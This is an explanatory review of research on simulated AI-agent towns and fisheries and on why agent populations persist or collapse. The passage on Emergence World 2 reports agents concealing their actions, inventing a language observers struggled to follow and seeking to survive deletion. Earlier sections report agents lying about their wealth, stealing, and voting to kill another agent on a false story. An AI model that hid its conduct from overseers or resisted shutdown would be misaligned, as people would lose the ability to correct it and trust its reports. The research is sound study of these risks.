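# Long-Run Stability of AI-Agent Economies and Institutions: What Governs Whether Agent Populations Persist or Collapse

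## Agent populations, shared resources and the ways they fail

An AI-agent society is a group of AI programs that share a simulated world, where they can talk, trade, work, vote and harm one another, and where their actions have lasting effects. Researchers build these worlds to watch how a population of agents develops over days or weeks. Some populations keep order until the simulation ends, some carry on amid constant theft and arson, and others die out within days, even when they started with the same town, laws and money as a population that did well. Researchers still disagree about why populations persist or collapse. The question matters in practice because, as *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) points out, customer-service agents and research assistants run continuously and alongside agents that their operator may not control, while most tests of agents last minutes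 or hours.

### How an agent works

Every agent in these worlds uses a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that takes in a text and produces a likely continuation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast are two examples of these underlying models. By itself, a language model does nothing between requests and does not remember them. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that a model's knowledge is stored in numerical weights set during training, so a fact that a user types into one conversation does not carry over to the next user's. An agent is a program that addresses both limits by calling the model in a loop. Each time, it shows the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model picks, and saves what happened.

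In Emergence World, a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI, the software writes each agent a new prompt before every turn. The prompt gives the time and weather, the other residents and their locations, and the agent's relationships, memories, needs and bank balance. It also includes a role profile with the agent's name, profession and aims. The software keeps the agent's memory outside the model, in a dated event log, a diary and a record of its relationship with each other resident. The agent acts by calling tools, which are named commands for actions such as walking somewhere, sending a message, voting or recharging. The software discards anything the model writes outside a tool call, so an agent that says it will go home and recharge, but calls no tool, does not move.

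Saved text lets an agent pursue a goal for days, but it also lets mistakes accumulate. Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) gives an example. Someone asks an agent in a virtual town what it is eating, and it answers "a bagel", although it is eating nothing. Its later prompts include that answer, so the agent acts as if it has food and stops looking for any.

To make a society, researchers connect many agents to one world engine, a program that tracks where everyone is, what they own and which buildings are standing. The engine checks each tool call and applies the result. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt Emergence World from its published prompts and logs and named their version CoordX World. They gave ten agents one turn each per game hour in a town of 25 places. Altera did not use turns, and its agents run planning, speech and movement in parallel and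 in real time. The agents of a society usually have different role profiles. A uniform population runs on one underlying model, and a mixed population runs on several.

### Rules, habits and offences

An institution is a set of rules that a group lives under, together with the way the group makes, changes and enforces them. Simulated institutions differ most in enforcement. Emergence World has a written constitution, a police station and a town hall where proposals need 70 per cent approval and can go as far as deleting an agent. But agents can ignore its ban on theft. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that a complaint to the police led to nothing, because the designers wanted to see how far agents would follow rules that nobody enforced. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulated fishery where laws are enforced automatically.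 The agents write their laws as short computer programs, a checker tries each law on a copy of the world, and the agents vote. The simulation then executes every law that passes in all later rounds, changing accounts, catch limits or membership whether the agents comply or not.

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, whether or not anyone has written it down. Five fishers who each take ten tons because they expect the others to do the same have a norm, even without a law. A written rule can also remain without a matching norm, as when a ban on theft stays in the constitution long after everyone has come to expect stealing.

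A violation is an act that the world's rules forbid. Violations are easy to count when each forbidden act has its own tool, because the log then records every punch and every theft. Akkil and colleagues count punches, thefts and arson. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also count intimidation, which made up almost all the crime in their first study, so the two projects' "crime" totals aren't comparable. Emergence World also forbids deception, but agents lie using the ordinary speech tools, so the log doesn't distinguish lies from other speech. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had a second language model read every action, then checked the actions it flagged against the town's credit ledger.

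### What "collapse" can mean

The word "collapse" covers largely unrelated events. A resource collapse occurs when a shared stock falls too low to recover. In GovSim, the fishing simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), this happens when fewer than five tons of fish are left, after which nobody can catch anything. All five agents are still running after the stock collapses, and the reported "survival rate" is the share of runs in which the fish lasted twelve months.

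Extinction means that every agent has died or stopped permanently. Population collapse comes well before that, and both Akkil and colleagues and Hyland-Wood and colleagues define it as fewer than half of the starting agents remaining. This threshold is rough because it ignores the condition of the survivors. A society that starts with ten agents counts as collapsed when four remain, even if those four trade and vote as before. The threshold also misses a society whose five remaining agents are about to run out of money.

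Some populations survive while their institutions fail. Proposals go without votes, or agents keep committing acts that the constitution forbids. Emergence AI reports that in its *Emergence World* project, a town of ten agents running on Gemini 3 Flash still had all ten after fifteen days, although they had committed 683 crimes. A town running on GPT-5-mini recorded two crimes, but all its agents died within a week, so ranking the two towns by crime would give the wrong order for survival.

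Even careful work mixes up the categories. Akkil and colleagues reserve the label "dysfunction without governance" for worlds with an intact population, but they apply it to the GPT-5-mini town, which had collapsed by their own definition.

### The arithmetic of a shared fishery

A fishery is the standard example of a common-pool resource, a stock that anyone in the group can draw on and that shrinks for all when the group overuses it. GovSim and Rehm's simulation share the same simple rule. Whatever the fishers leave in the lake doubles before the next round, up to the most that the lake can hold:

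S(t+1) = min(C, 2 · max(0, S(t) − H))

Here S(t) is the stock before the harvest in round t, H is the total catch and C is the capacity. The inner "max" keeps the stock from going below zero. With C = 100 tons and five agents each catching 10 tons, the total catch is 50 tons. The remaining 50 tons double to 100, so the lake refills every round. Fifty tons is therefore the sustainable harvest, the largest total catch that the stock can replace by the next round. If each agent catches 12 tons instead, the total is 60. The stock before each harvest then falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and the third harvest empties the lake.

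Smaller excesses lead to the same end a little later:

| Catch per agent (tons) | Total catch | Stock before each harvest | Lake empty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 50 | 100, 100, 100, ... | never |
| four take 10, one takes 11 | 51 | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 | 6th harvest |
| 11 each | 55 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | 4th harvest |
| 12 each | 60 | 100, 80, 40 | 3rd harvest |

One fisher taking one extra ton a month is enough to destroy the lake in half a year, because the shortfall doubles as the fish reproduce. As long as the lake is neither full nor empty, the stock S and the total monthly catch H satisfy S(t+1) − 2H = 2 · (S(t) − 2H), so the gap between the stock and twice the catch doubles every month. With a catch of 60 tons, the stock starts 20 tons below twice the catch, then falls to 40 below, then 80.

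By the same arithmetic, a group that overfishes once can still empty the lake after returning to a quota that used to be safe. Suppose the five agents take 12 tons each in the first month, see the stock drop to 80 tons, and go back to taking 10 tons each. The stock then falls from 80 to 60 to 20 tons, and the fourth harvest empties the lake. Ten tons each is sustainable only when the lake is full, because the limit is half of the current stock. At 80 tons, the agents can take 8 tons each to keep the stock steady, or 6 tons each to have a full lake again the next month. A fixed quota fails after a single bad month, even if it is fair and every agent keeps to it. The group needs a rule that adjusts the catch to the current stock, or a way to change its rule in time.

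Under the equation alone, the fish stock can recover from any loss short of extinction. A single ton, left unfished, grows back to 100 tons in seven rounds. GovSim's five-ton threshold is an extra rule that makes a deep decline permanent.

### Upkeep

In a basic fishery simulation, agents only have to limit their catch. Many newer simulations add upkeep, so an agent must also keep earning to survive. Rehm's fishers each need 7 units of catch per round. Any shortfall comes out of an agent's savings, and an agent whose savings can't cover it leaves the game permanently. Five agents therefore need 35 units per round, and a lake with a capacity of 100 yields 50, so a catch of 7 to 10 units each is safe. Agents start to starve below that range, and the fish stock starts to shrink above it.

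Upkeep also makes repair harder. In the example of the one bad month, the lake would refill at once if each agent caught only 6 units, but an agent needs more than that, so every agent would have to live partly on savings. However much they restrain themselves, n agents that each need u units can live off the lake only if n · u is at most C/2. At a capacity of 56, one of the settings that Rehm tested, the lake yields 28 units, which is exactly enough for four agents. A fifth could survive only on savings or gifts. Agents can therefore starve while the fish stock is healthy, which is one more reason to treat resource collapse and extinction separately.

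Energy is the scarce resource in the simulated towns. In Emergence World, an agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three, and the regular way to earn more is to produce something others can inspect, such as a blog post or a log of executed code, present it at a periodic meeting, and win the other agents' votes. Agents can also receive credits as gifts or steal them. An agent with credits still has to go home and call the recharge tool. Every step is easy, but an agent that forgets one for long enough dies, even if nobody attacks it.

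In CoordX World, an agent's energy falls from 100 to zero in six game hours, and an agent that stays at zero for ten hours dies. Hyland-Wood and colleagues sped this process up to fit runs of two or three game days. At one turn per hour, an agent that starts with full energy and never recharges dies after about sixteen turns. A recharge costs one credit, which agents earn by working paid shifts.

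*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller simulation in which agents spend energy on every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate. Each call to the model uses 0.015 · T · √S units of energy, where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A thousand tokens therefore use about 30 units for a model of size 4 and about 45 for a model of size 9. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions correctly, with 200 units for an easy question and 800 for a hard one. An agent that does nothing loses 10 units, plus the energy it used to make that decision. An agent shuts down when its energy reaches zero, though in this simulation another agent can revive it by giving it energy. The simulation ends when all the agents are at zero, because none can revive the others.

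### Where the experiments come from

Researchers studied both shared resources and upkeep before language models existed. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all, on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. The gain from one more animal goes to its owner, while all the herdsmen bear the overgrazing, and Hardin concluded that these incentives lead to ruin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later challenged this conclusion with field studies of communities that had governed their own commons for generations. Epstein and Axtell (1996) included upkeep in Sugarscape, the computer model they presented in *Growing Artificial Societies*. Its agents looked around, walked to the richest patch of sugar in view and ate. Every move burned sugar, and an agent with none left died. Trade, combat and the formation of groups emerged from rules of this kind.

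Epstein and Axtell wrote their agents' rules by hand. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Julien Perolat and colleagues used agents that learned by trial and error which behaviour in a commons brought rewards. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, used language models to power the agents in Smallville, a sandbox town similar to the game The Sims. Altera's *Project Sid* then placed populations of ten to more than a thousand agents in the game Minecraft, where they took up specialised trades, obeyed and amended common rules, and spread a religion. Its fifty-agent simulations ran for a little over four hours, or twelve days of game time. Emergence World ran for longer, lasting fifteen real days.

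These newer experiments support competing explanations of what keeps a population going. The underlying model may matter most, since Akkil and colleagues gave five towns the same roles, laws and resources, changed only the models, and got outcomes ranging from orderly government to extinction. The rules may matter more, since Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a single model and ended all crime by having software refuse every forbidden act. The surrounding population may also matter, because agents running the same model broke the rules at different rates in mixed-model and single-model towns. Resources may outweigh all of these, because Rehm's self-governing fishers mostly avoided starvation on a rich lake but almost never did on a poor one. It may also be too early to tell, because three runs of CoordX World under identical rules ended with anywhere from two to seven of the ten agents alive.

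## The case that the underlying model decides

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Emergence World. In March and April 2026, Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town, each with ten agents and a planned length of fifteen days. In every copy, the residents had the same names, professions and aims, and started with the same money, laws and tools. Four copies each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI or GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth mixed all four. Of the single-model towns, one kept all its residents and recorded no crimes, one kept all its residents but recorded hundreds of crimes, and two were empty within a week. Only the model differed among these four towns, so on this view it must have caused the different outcomes.

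How much this proves depends on what agents had to do to survive in the town and whether anything besides the model differed.

### How the town works

The map has more than forty places, including homes, shops, public squares, a library, a police station and a town hall. The clock and weather follow New York City's. Agents can read real news and search the internet, so they react to events that Emergence AI didn't script.

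An agent has more than 120 tools but never sees them all at once. About thirty are always available, for moving around, sending messages, planning and keeping notes. The software adds about forty others, such as hugging, punching or posting on the public billboard, when the agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. Up to fifty more depend on circumstances. For instance, an agent has to visit the police station to file a complaint, and some shared activities need the other agent's consent. Agents therefore have to explore to learn what they can do. They can also propose new tools at the town hall. If the vote succeeds and a reviewing program accepts the code, every resident can use the tool.

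The software enforces these conditions but does nothing to stop crime. A thief only has to stand close to the victim, and the theft tool takes all the victim's credits, up to ten. An arsonist only has to be at the building, which then burns for four hours and keeps everyone out.

Each prompt lists four needs on a scale from 0 to 100. Knowledge rises when the agent does research at the library or runs experiments. Self-care falls as the agent uses its cognitive resources and recovers when the agent looks after itself at home. Influence rises with accepted proposals, good blog posts and billboard notices. It also rises with physical contact, including hugs and punches, although the same passage describes violence as criminal. Of the four needs, only a lack of energy can kill the agent. The prompt includes a warning about this in capital letters, but an agent can still spend days on the other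 three.

Agents get new credits for recharging mainly from grants they award one another by vote at a landmark called Victory Arch, where they can also vote that nobody deserves a grant. Gifts and thefts only move credits between agents, so a town that awards no grants has to live on the thirty credits it started with.

Any agent may put a proposal to the town hall, and the proposer automatically counts as a vote in favour. Under the 70 per cent rule, a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes, and four opponents can block it. A hidden administrator, a language model that is not a resident, carries out whatever passes. It can amend the constitution, register a tool, change a setting of the simulation, or create or delete an agent. Agents die only if they run out of energy or are deleted by vote.

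The constitution starts with five articles. Article 1 allows amendments. Article 2 obliges every agent to take part in the billboard, the proposals and the grants, and makes silence a breach of civic duty. Article 3 ties an agent's standing to measurable output, such as code or structures, and takes influence over the town's resources away from agents that achieve nothing tangible. Article 4 lets agents rename or redefine themselves but holds them responsible for what they did before. Article 5 reserves credits for contributions to the city. The prompt and the tool descriptions, rather than these articles, ban theft and violence, so an agent reads that theft is criminal when it is about to choose the theft tool.

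Akkil and colleagues gave all five towns the same schedule of weather and news and left each model at its vendor's default settings. The text the agents read still differed in one small way, because each prompt names the model powering the agent.

### Four populations, four outcomes

The figures below come from one run of each uniform town, which Akkil and colleagues chose as representative.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5-mini |
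|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 (extinct in about 4 days) | 0 (extinct within 7 days) |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 |
| Votes on proposals | 332, with 98% in favour | moderate number, 55–85% in favour | few | none |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% |
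| Standard tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% |

Within a day, Claude's agents had approved twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity, a rule that public research claims must be testable, a system of reputation scores and a market for exchanging credits. By the end they had added 32 articles to the original five. Across 58 proposals they cast 332 votes, 98 per cent of them in favour.

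Akkil and colleagues treat 55 to 85 per cent in favour as a healthy range, and anything higher as a sign of rubber-stamping. By that measure, the most orderly town had the least healthy politics. The totals imply that its agents cast only five to eight votes against proposals in fifteen days. Blocking a proposal takes four opposing votes, so they can't have rejected more than two of the 58. Yet every agent had been instructed in the prompt to weigh the pros and cons and not simply vote for everything.

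The voting rules probably exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passes automatically at the sixth vote besides the proposer's, so three of the ten residents may never vote on it, and the count leaves out any doubts they have. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this pattern. Agents may also have settled their differences in conversation before voting. In their paper, Akkil and colleagues take the large number of votes as a sign of real engagement, but in their post for the company they conclude that meaningful dissent was largely absent. The town added many new articles, but their number doesn't show whether agents obeyed the laws they had passed. Its agents also told more confirmed lies than those of any other town, mostly by claiming to be poor while they held credits.

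All of Gemini's agents also survived, but they were still committing crimes at a steady pace when the run ended, and they averaged about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The town was otherwise busy and sociable. The agents used the town hall, disagreed at a healthy rate and added 12 articles. They wrote more public posts and visited more of the town than Claude's agents did. Agents can label one another as friends, rivals, collaborators and so on, and Gemini's ten agents declared 43 of the 90 possible links. Akkil and colleagues call the outcome "shared hallucination with sustained conflict" because the agents kept up elaborate common stories that didn't match the state of the town.

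In the Grok town, the intelligence specialist, Blackbox, punched the conflict mediator, Anchor, on the first day, and Anchor hit back within a minute. By the end of that day, five of the ten agents had broken the law. The agents kept punching, threatening and robbing one another until the population died out about four days after the start. They made only a few proposals and never added an article to the constitution.

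The amount of crime doesn't explain why Grok's town died out and Gemini's survived. Grok's 183 crimes also average about 4.6 per agent per day over ten agents and four days, although the rate among living agents was higher because the population was shrinking. Crime made up a slightly smaller share of all actions in the Grok town (4.6 per cent) than in the Gemini town (5.3 per cent).

The agents in the GPT-5-mini town made proposals but never voted on them. They wrote only 12 posts, declared one relationship and left most of the map unexplored. Akkil and colleagues say the agents died because they failed to take the actions that survival required. An agent that never votes continually breaches Article 2, but the crime count leaves out such breaches, so the town looks almost perfectly law-abiding.

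Two of the uniform towns, Claude's and Gemini's, lasted long enough to compare their economies. Akkil and colleagues measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone holds the same amount and approaches one when one agent holds nearly everything. They measured trade by the credits agents voluntarily gave or paid one another, per agent per day. Claude's town had a Gini of 0.48 and trade of 0.81 credits, or roughly 120 credits over the whole run. Gemini's had a Gini of 0.51 and trade of 1.40 credits, or about 210 over the run. Neither town met the standard they suggest for a healthy economy, which is a Gini below 0.40 with trade above one credit.

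The gap between 0.48 and 0.51 is too small to mean much with ten agents, since a change in one agent's wealth can shift the Gini noticeably. Its small size is surprising, though, given that Gemini's agents could rob one another and Claude's never did. The mixed town traded far more, at 4.44 credits. Its Gini of 0.59 isn't comparable with the others because it covers only three survivors. Under the usual formula, the Gini can't exceed 0.67 for three agents or 0.90 for ten, so the mixed town's survivors were close to the most unequal distribution possible.

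### What the comparison supports

The strongest evidence for the model comes from comparing the same resident across towns. Flora, the resource strategist, has a role profile that calls for taxes and penalties to make inaction expensive. In Claude's town, Flora proposed a tax on inactivity, which became law after six neighbours voted for it. In Grok's town, Flora went after the same kind of target by threatening Anchor on the first evening with the words "tax evaders pay first" and stealing Anchor's credits five minutes later. Kade, the risk researcher, has instructions to take the risks that others avoid. Kade took 1,826 actions in Claude's town without a violation, while 3.6 per cent of Kade's actions in Grok's town were violations.

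The towns also differed in much more than crime. One population wrote 32 laws, and another never voted. It is hard to see how chance could produce differences like these, though an unlucky punch on the first day might start a feud. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, and its general character stayed the same although the numbers varied. When they define their crime measure, they state that a high count under identical rules points to the model rather than the environment.

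Elsewhere they are much more careful, presenting the towns as illustrations of what the platform can measure, making no causal claims about the models and declining to rank them. They publish one run per town and don't report how many others they did or how much the results varied. The results may vary widely, as they did in CoordX World, where the number of survivors ranged from two to seven. Still, the difference between a town that keeps all ten residents and one that loses all ten is larger than that, and if the repeated runs really did give similar results, luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

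The choice of models is a more serious limit. Simulating ten agents for fifteen days is expensive, so Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models instead of each company's best. They describe the four as matched in cost, but the match is loose, because Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above the smaller Haiku, while "Flash", "Fast" and "mini" are the light versions of their families. The most successful population may therefore have had the most capable model. Akkil and colleagues also list the Grok version as "non-reasoning", meaning it answers without first working through the problem at length. Its town died out, which is evidence about that configuration, and a reasoning version of Grok might have done better or worse.

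It is also unclear which property of a model matters. A population needs agents that can keep up a routine of earning and recharging and that leave one another alone. Gemini's agents managed only the first. GPT-5-mini's managed only the second, so an operator who picked a model for its good conduct could still see the population die out.

The design also can't show that the model matters more than the rules, because the rules never changed. Every town had laws that the software didn't enforce, so only the agents' own choices prevented theft, and differences between models in their willingness to steal had their full effect. If the software had refused to carry out thefts, the same models would have had identical theft records. The experiment shows that the model can make an enormous difference under weak rules, but not how much difference it would make under strong ones.

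Akkil and colleagues don't themselves conclude that the model decides. They argue that safety tests should cover the whole system, including the population, the environment and the feedback between them, partly because Claude's agents committed a few crimes in the mixed town. Their general conclusions are about how agent societies develop, and the data support some of them much better than others.

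Akkil and colleagues report that the towns' crime curves separated within the first week and that each town's final condition was essentially fixed by then, so an operator might be able to predict trouble from the first few days. The early separation is visible in the logs. By the third date, the language model that screened the agents' actions had flagged 244 possible violations in Grok's town, 90 in Gemini's, 12 in GPT-5-mini's and none in Claude's. These raw flags overstate the number of violations, but the order is clear.

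It is less clear whether a town's first week predicts its later condition. Two of the four uniform towns were already extinct after a week, so their condition could not change. Early crime would have been a poor guide to survival, since on the third day Gemini's town looked much worse than GPT-5-mini's, which died. The screening model flagged nothing in Claude's town until the tenth day but had flagged 29 statements by the end, so a first-week check would have missed the lies. Nobody has yet tested a forecast on towns whose outcome the forecaster didn't know.

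Akkil and colleagues also conclude that societies of agents end up in one of a few distinct conditions rather than somewhere on a continuous scale. They call these conditions attractors, meaning states that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. Five towns are too few to show this. The researchers assigned the labels themselves from a list of five categories, and each town received a different one. Evidence of clustering would be several populations reaching the same state, ideally with different models or starting conditions. The repeated runs might provide some of that evidence, but their figures are unpublished.

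In the company's post, Akkil and colleagues suggest that coordination in such societies either emerges fully or collapses at once, which would leave human supervisors too little time to step in. Grok's town fits that description, but Gemini's does not, because it had its full population, a functioning town hall and constant crime for fifteen days. Akkil and colleagues also propose a trade-off between creativity and stability, because the town with the richest conversation was the most violent. This is only a guess, since the comparison has one town on each side.

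### Press coverage and a second season

The press mostly reported the result as a contest between models. The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), in Fortune, called Claude the safest and reported that Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days. The numbers are roughly right, but the headline ranks the models, which Akkil and colleagues had declined to do, and "safest" leaves out the lies in Claude's town. *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, makes the opposite simplification and describes the result in all five worlds as chaos. That is hard to reconcile with a town that recorded no crimes and passed twelve measures on its first day.

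Verdict, a British trade publication, stayed closer to the finding that different models can behave very differently under identical rules. It also repeated Emergence AI's claim to have the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end its own existence. The agent, Mira, had cast the deciding vote for its own deletion. Verdict also reported the company's call for stronger safeguards based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to guarantee that software stays within set limits. Emergence AI builds agents for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how safe businesses believe agents are. This is no reason to doubt its counts of crimes and survivors, but its recommendations should be considered separately.

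In the uniform towns, Claude's agents survived without committing any crimes, while Grok's committed 183 and still died. These results don't support the headline of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which presented crime as a means of survival. The headline also raised the question of whether agents would do the same in the real world.

Emergence AI planned a second season with stronger models. On the project's public code page, Akkil and colleagues announced towns running on Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, along with another mixed town. This would help show whether the first season's results hold for each company's models in general or only for the cheaper versions. It would also replace the non-reasoning Grok with a reasoning one.

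The company published the results of Emergence World 2 in September 2026. 杨's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, describes seven identical worlds that ran for sixteen days, each with different agents, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This time the researchers disturbed the towns with phishing attacks and disinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted a false story from other agents without checking it and voted to kill another agent. According to the researchers, agents also gave in to social pressure, developed a language that human observers found hard to understand and tried to conceal what they were doing. When they believed that humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

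These results suggest that newer agents can still make bad collective decisions. They provide little evidence about whether the model decides a population's fate, because 杨 doesn't report survivors or crimes by model, and the staged attacks make the second season a different test from the first. If Grok's agents had survived the second season, the cause could have been the newer model, the changed conditions or both. To separate these causes, the researchers would have to run the new models in the undisturbed town of the first season, or the old models through the same attacks.

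## The case that rules and institutions decide

Emergence World kept the rules fixed and changed the model. People who think institutions matter more would keep the agents and change the rules. They hold that the same group can ruin a shared resource under one set of rules and preserve it under another. If they are right, whether a population survives depends less on the character of its members than on who may take what, who can see them take it, and what happens to anyone who takes too much. The idea comes from research on human communities.

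### Communities that kept their commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed successfully, some for centuries, with others that their users had failed to govern. One success was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. Their cooperative listed the fishing sites, and every September the fishers drew lots for starting places. Each day every boat moved one site east until January, and one site west after that, so all of them had the same chance at the migrating fish. The fishers hardly needed guards, because anyone who took a good site out of turn would meet the crew assigned to it. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, the fishers never settled on workable rules, and too many boats competed for the catch.

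The Swiss village of Törbel had a simpler rule for its alpine pasture. From 1517, nobody could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed over the winter. The official who enforced the limit kept half of the fines.

From cases like these Ostrom drew eight design principles that long-lived commons tended to share. Most of them are easy to build into a simulated world:

| Principle | In a human commons | In an agent world |
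|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | The engine fixes the list of agents and the size of the stock |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits follow the season, the place and the supply | A catch limit can follow the stock each round |
| Collective choice | Most users can help change the rules | Agents vote on laws or leaders |
| Monitoring | Users watch one another, or hire someone who answers to them | The engine records every catch and can publish it |
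| Graduated sanctions | A first offence costs little, a repeated one much more | The engine can fine, suspend and finally expel |
| Cheap conflict resolution | Users settle disputes quickly and locally | Agents discuss disputes, or one of them judges |
| Recognised right to organise | Outside authorities respect the users' rules | Depends on whether the researchers leave the agents' rules alone |
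| Nested layers | Large systems have local groups inside wider ones | Rare, since most simulations have one group of five to twenty agents |

Human communities and simulations differ most in monitoring. Communities spend much effort finding out who took what, while a simulation can record this perfectly and automatically. Publishing that record in an experiment removes one of the hardest problems in Ostrom's cases. Ostrom found her principles by comparing cases, and she declined to call them necessary conditions for success.

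### When keeping an agreement pays

Game theory offers a reason why even selfish users might keep such agreements. Its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the other player gets S, the sucker's payoff. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. Because T > R > P > S, defecting is always the better choice in a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

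Now let the same two players meet repeatedly, with a probability δ that each round leads to another. Suppose both follow a strategy of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect

R + δR + δ²R + ... = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects at once gets T in this round and P in every later one:

T + δP + δ²P + ... = T + δP / (1 − δ)

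Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator, T − R, is what a defector gains in the current round, and the denominator, T − P, is the gap between the best payoff and the payoff after retaliation. S drops out because a player considering defection never receives it. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition is δ ≥ 2/4 = 0.5. At 0.5, a cooperator expects 3/0.5 = 6 points and a defector expects 5 + 1 = 6. If the chance of another round is higher, cooperation earns more points.

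Institutions can change each term. Stable membership raises δ. A fine of one point for every defection lowers T to 4 and P to 0, which cuts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25.

Cooperation can last when this condition holds, but it is not guaranteed. If each player expects the other to defect, defecting remains the best reply however high δ is. The threat of retaliation also suits a fishery poorly, because retaliating means overfishing, and a single misread catch could lead the whole group to empty the lake. Graduated sanctions avoid this because a small fine punishes the offender without more overfishing.

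### A commons with talk and no law

GovSim, the simulation of five fishers described earlier, placed language models in a commons with almost no institutions. It is now mainly of historical interest because its newest models date from spring 2024. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, a mayor announced what each had taken, and then they talked. They could agree on a quota, but nothing enforced it. Their instructions were to maximise long-run income over "many months", with no end date, so they had a reason to conserve fish.

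Piatti and colleagues also tested two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet they produce pollutes one per cent of its water. Of the 45 combinations of fifteen models and three scenarios, 43 ended in collapse. The exceptions were GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the fishery. Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other.

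The count of 43 slightly overstates the failures, because a combination counted as a success only if the resource survived in every run. Claude 3 Opus, for example, preserved the pasture in four runs out of five. GPT-4-turbo never lost the lake but lost the pasture in the second month of every run, although both resources follow the same equation. Piatti and colleagues suspect that the fishery is easier because an agent has to think only about fish, while a shepherd has to work out how much grass the sheep will eat.

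When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly conversation from four of the better models, overuse of the resource rose by 22 per cent, so even talk without enforcement helped. The agents used it to bargain and share information, and only one per cent of what they said fell in the category covering excuses and punishment. They still managed some discipline in another test, where a newcomer told to maximise profit joined four agents who had fished together for three months. The newcomer took a large first catch, then cut back after the others talked to it.

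In the second change, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence prompting the agents to ask what would happen if everyone did as they did, a test known in moral philosophy as universalization. Groups survived four months longer on average. But in the same sentence, the researchers also gave the agents a specific amount and told them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than that.

### What the reproductions found

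Later teams reran GovSim to find out which part of that sentence had helped. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, 2026) found that most of the gain came from the number, and that prompts with explicit figures consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models benefited a great deal from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. The prompt therefore worked more like a published quota than a lesson in ethics, which is close to Ostrom's idea of a rule that fits local conditions.

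*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model and found that the same models passed and failed as in the original study. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the extra sentence, but took the maximum sustainable catch in all twelve months with it. With two small Llama 2 models, the fishery collapsed in the first month either way, so an agent still has to be able to use the information.

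Better models needed less help. Curvo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 sustained the lake's fish stock for a year on the ordinary instructions and caught 99.5 per cent of the possible total. Silverio found that even a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 could sustain the resource, which overturns the original finding that only the largest models can. This evidence favours the underlying model over the rules as the explanation for survival, and it suggests that many of the early collapses resulted from arithmetic errors. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to pick a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30 per cent of the time, and a model's score on that test correlated closely with how long its group survived.

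One result fits neither explanation well. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where residents must clear the rubbish before it makes the place unliveable. The mathematics stayed the same, yet nearly every model lasted the full year, including several that had emptied the lake within two months. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they had never discussed as fishers. Curvo and colleagues suggest the cause may be loss aversion, or habits the models picked up from human writing about household chores. If it is those habits, agents arrive with norms, and a rule works better when it resembles an arrangement they already know.

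### Elected leaders

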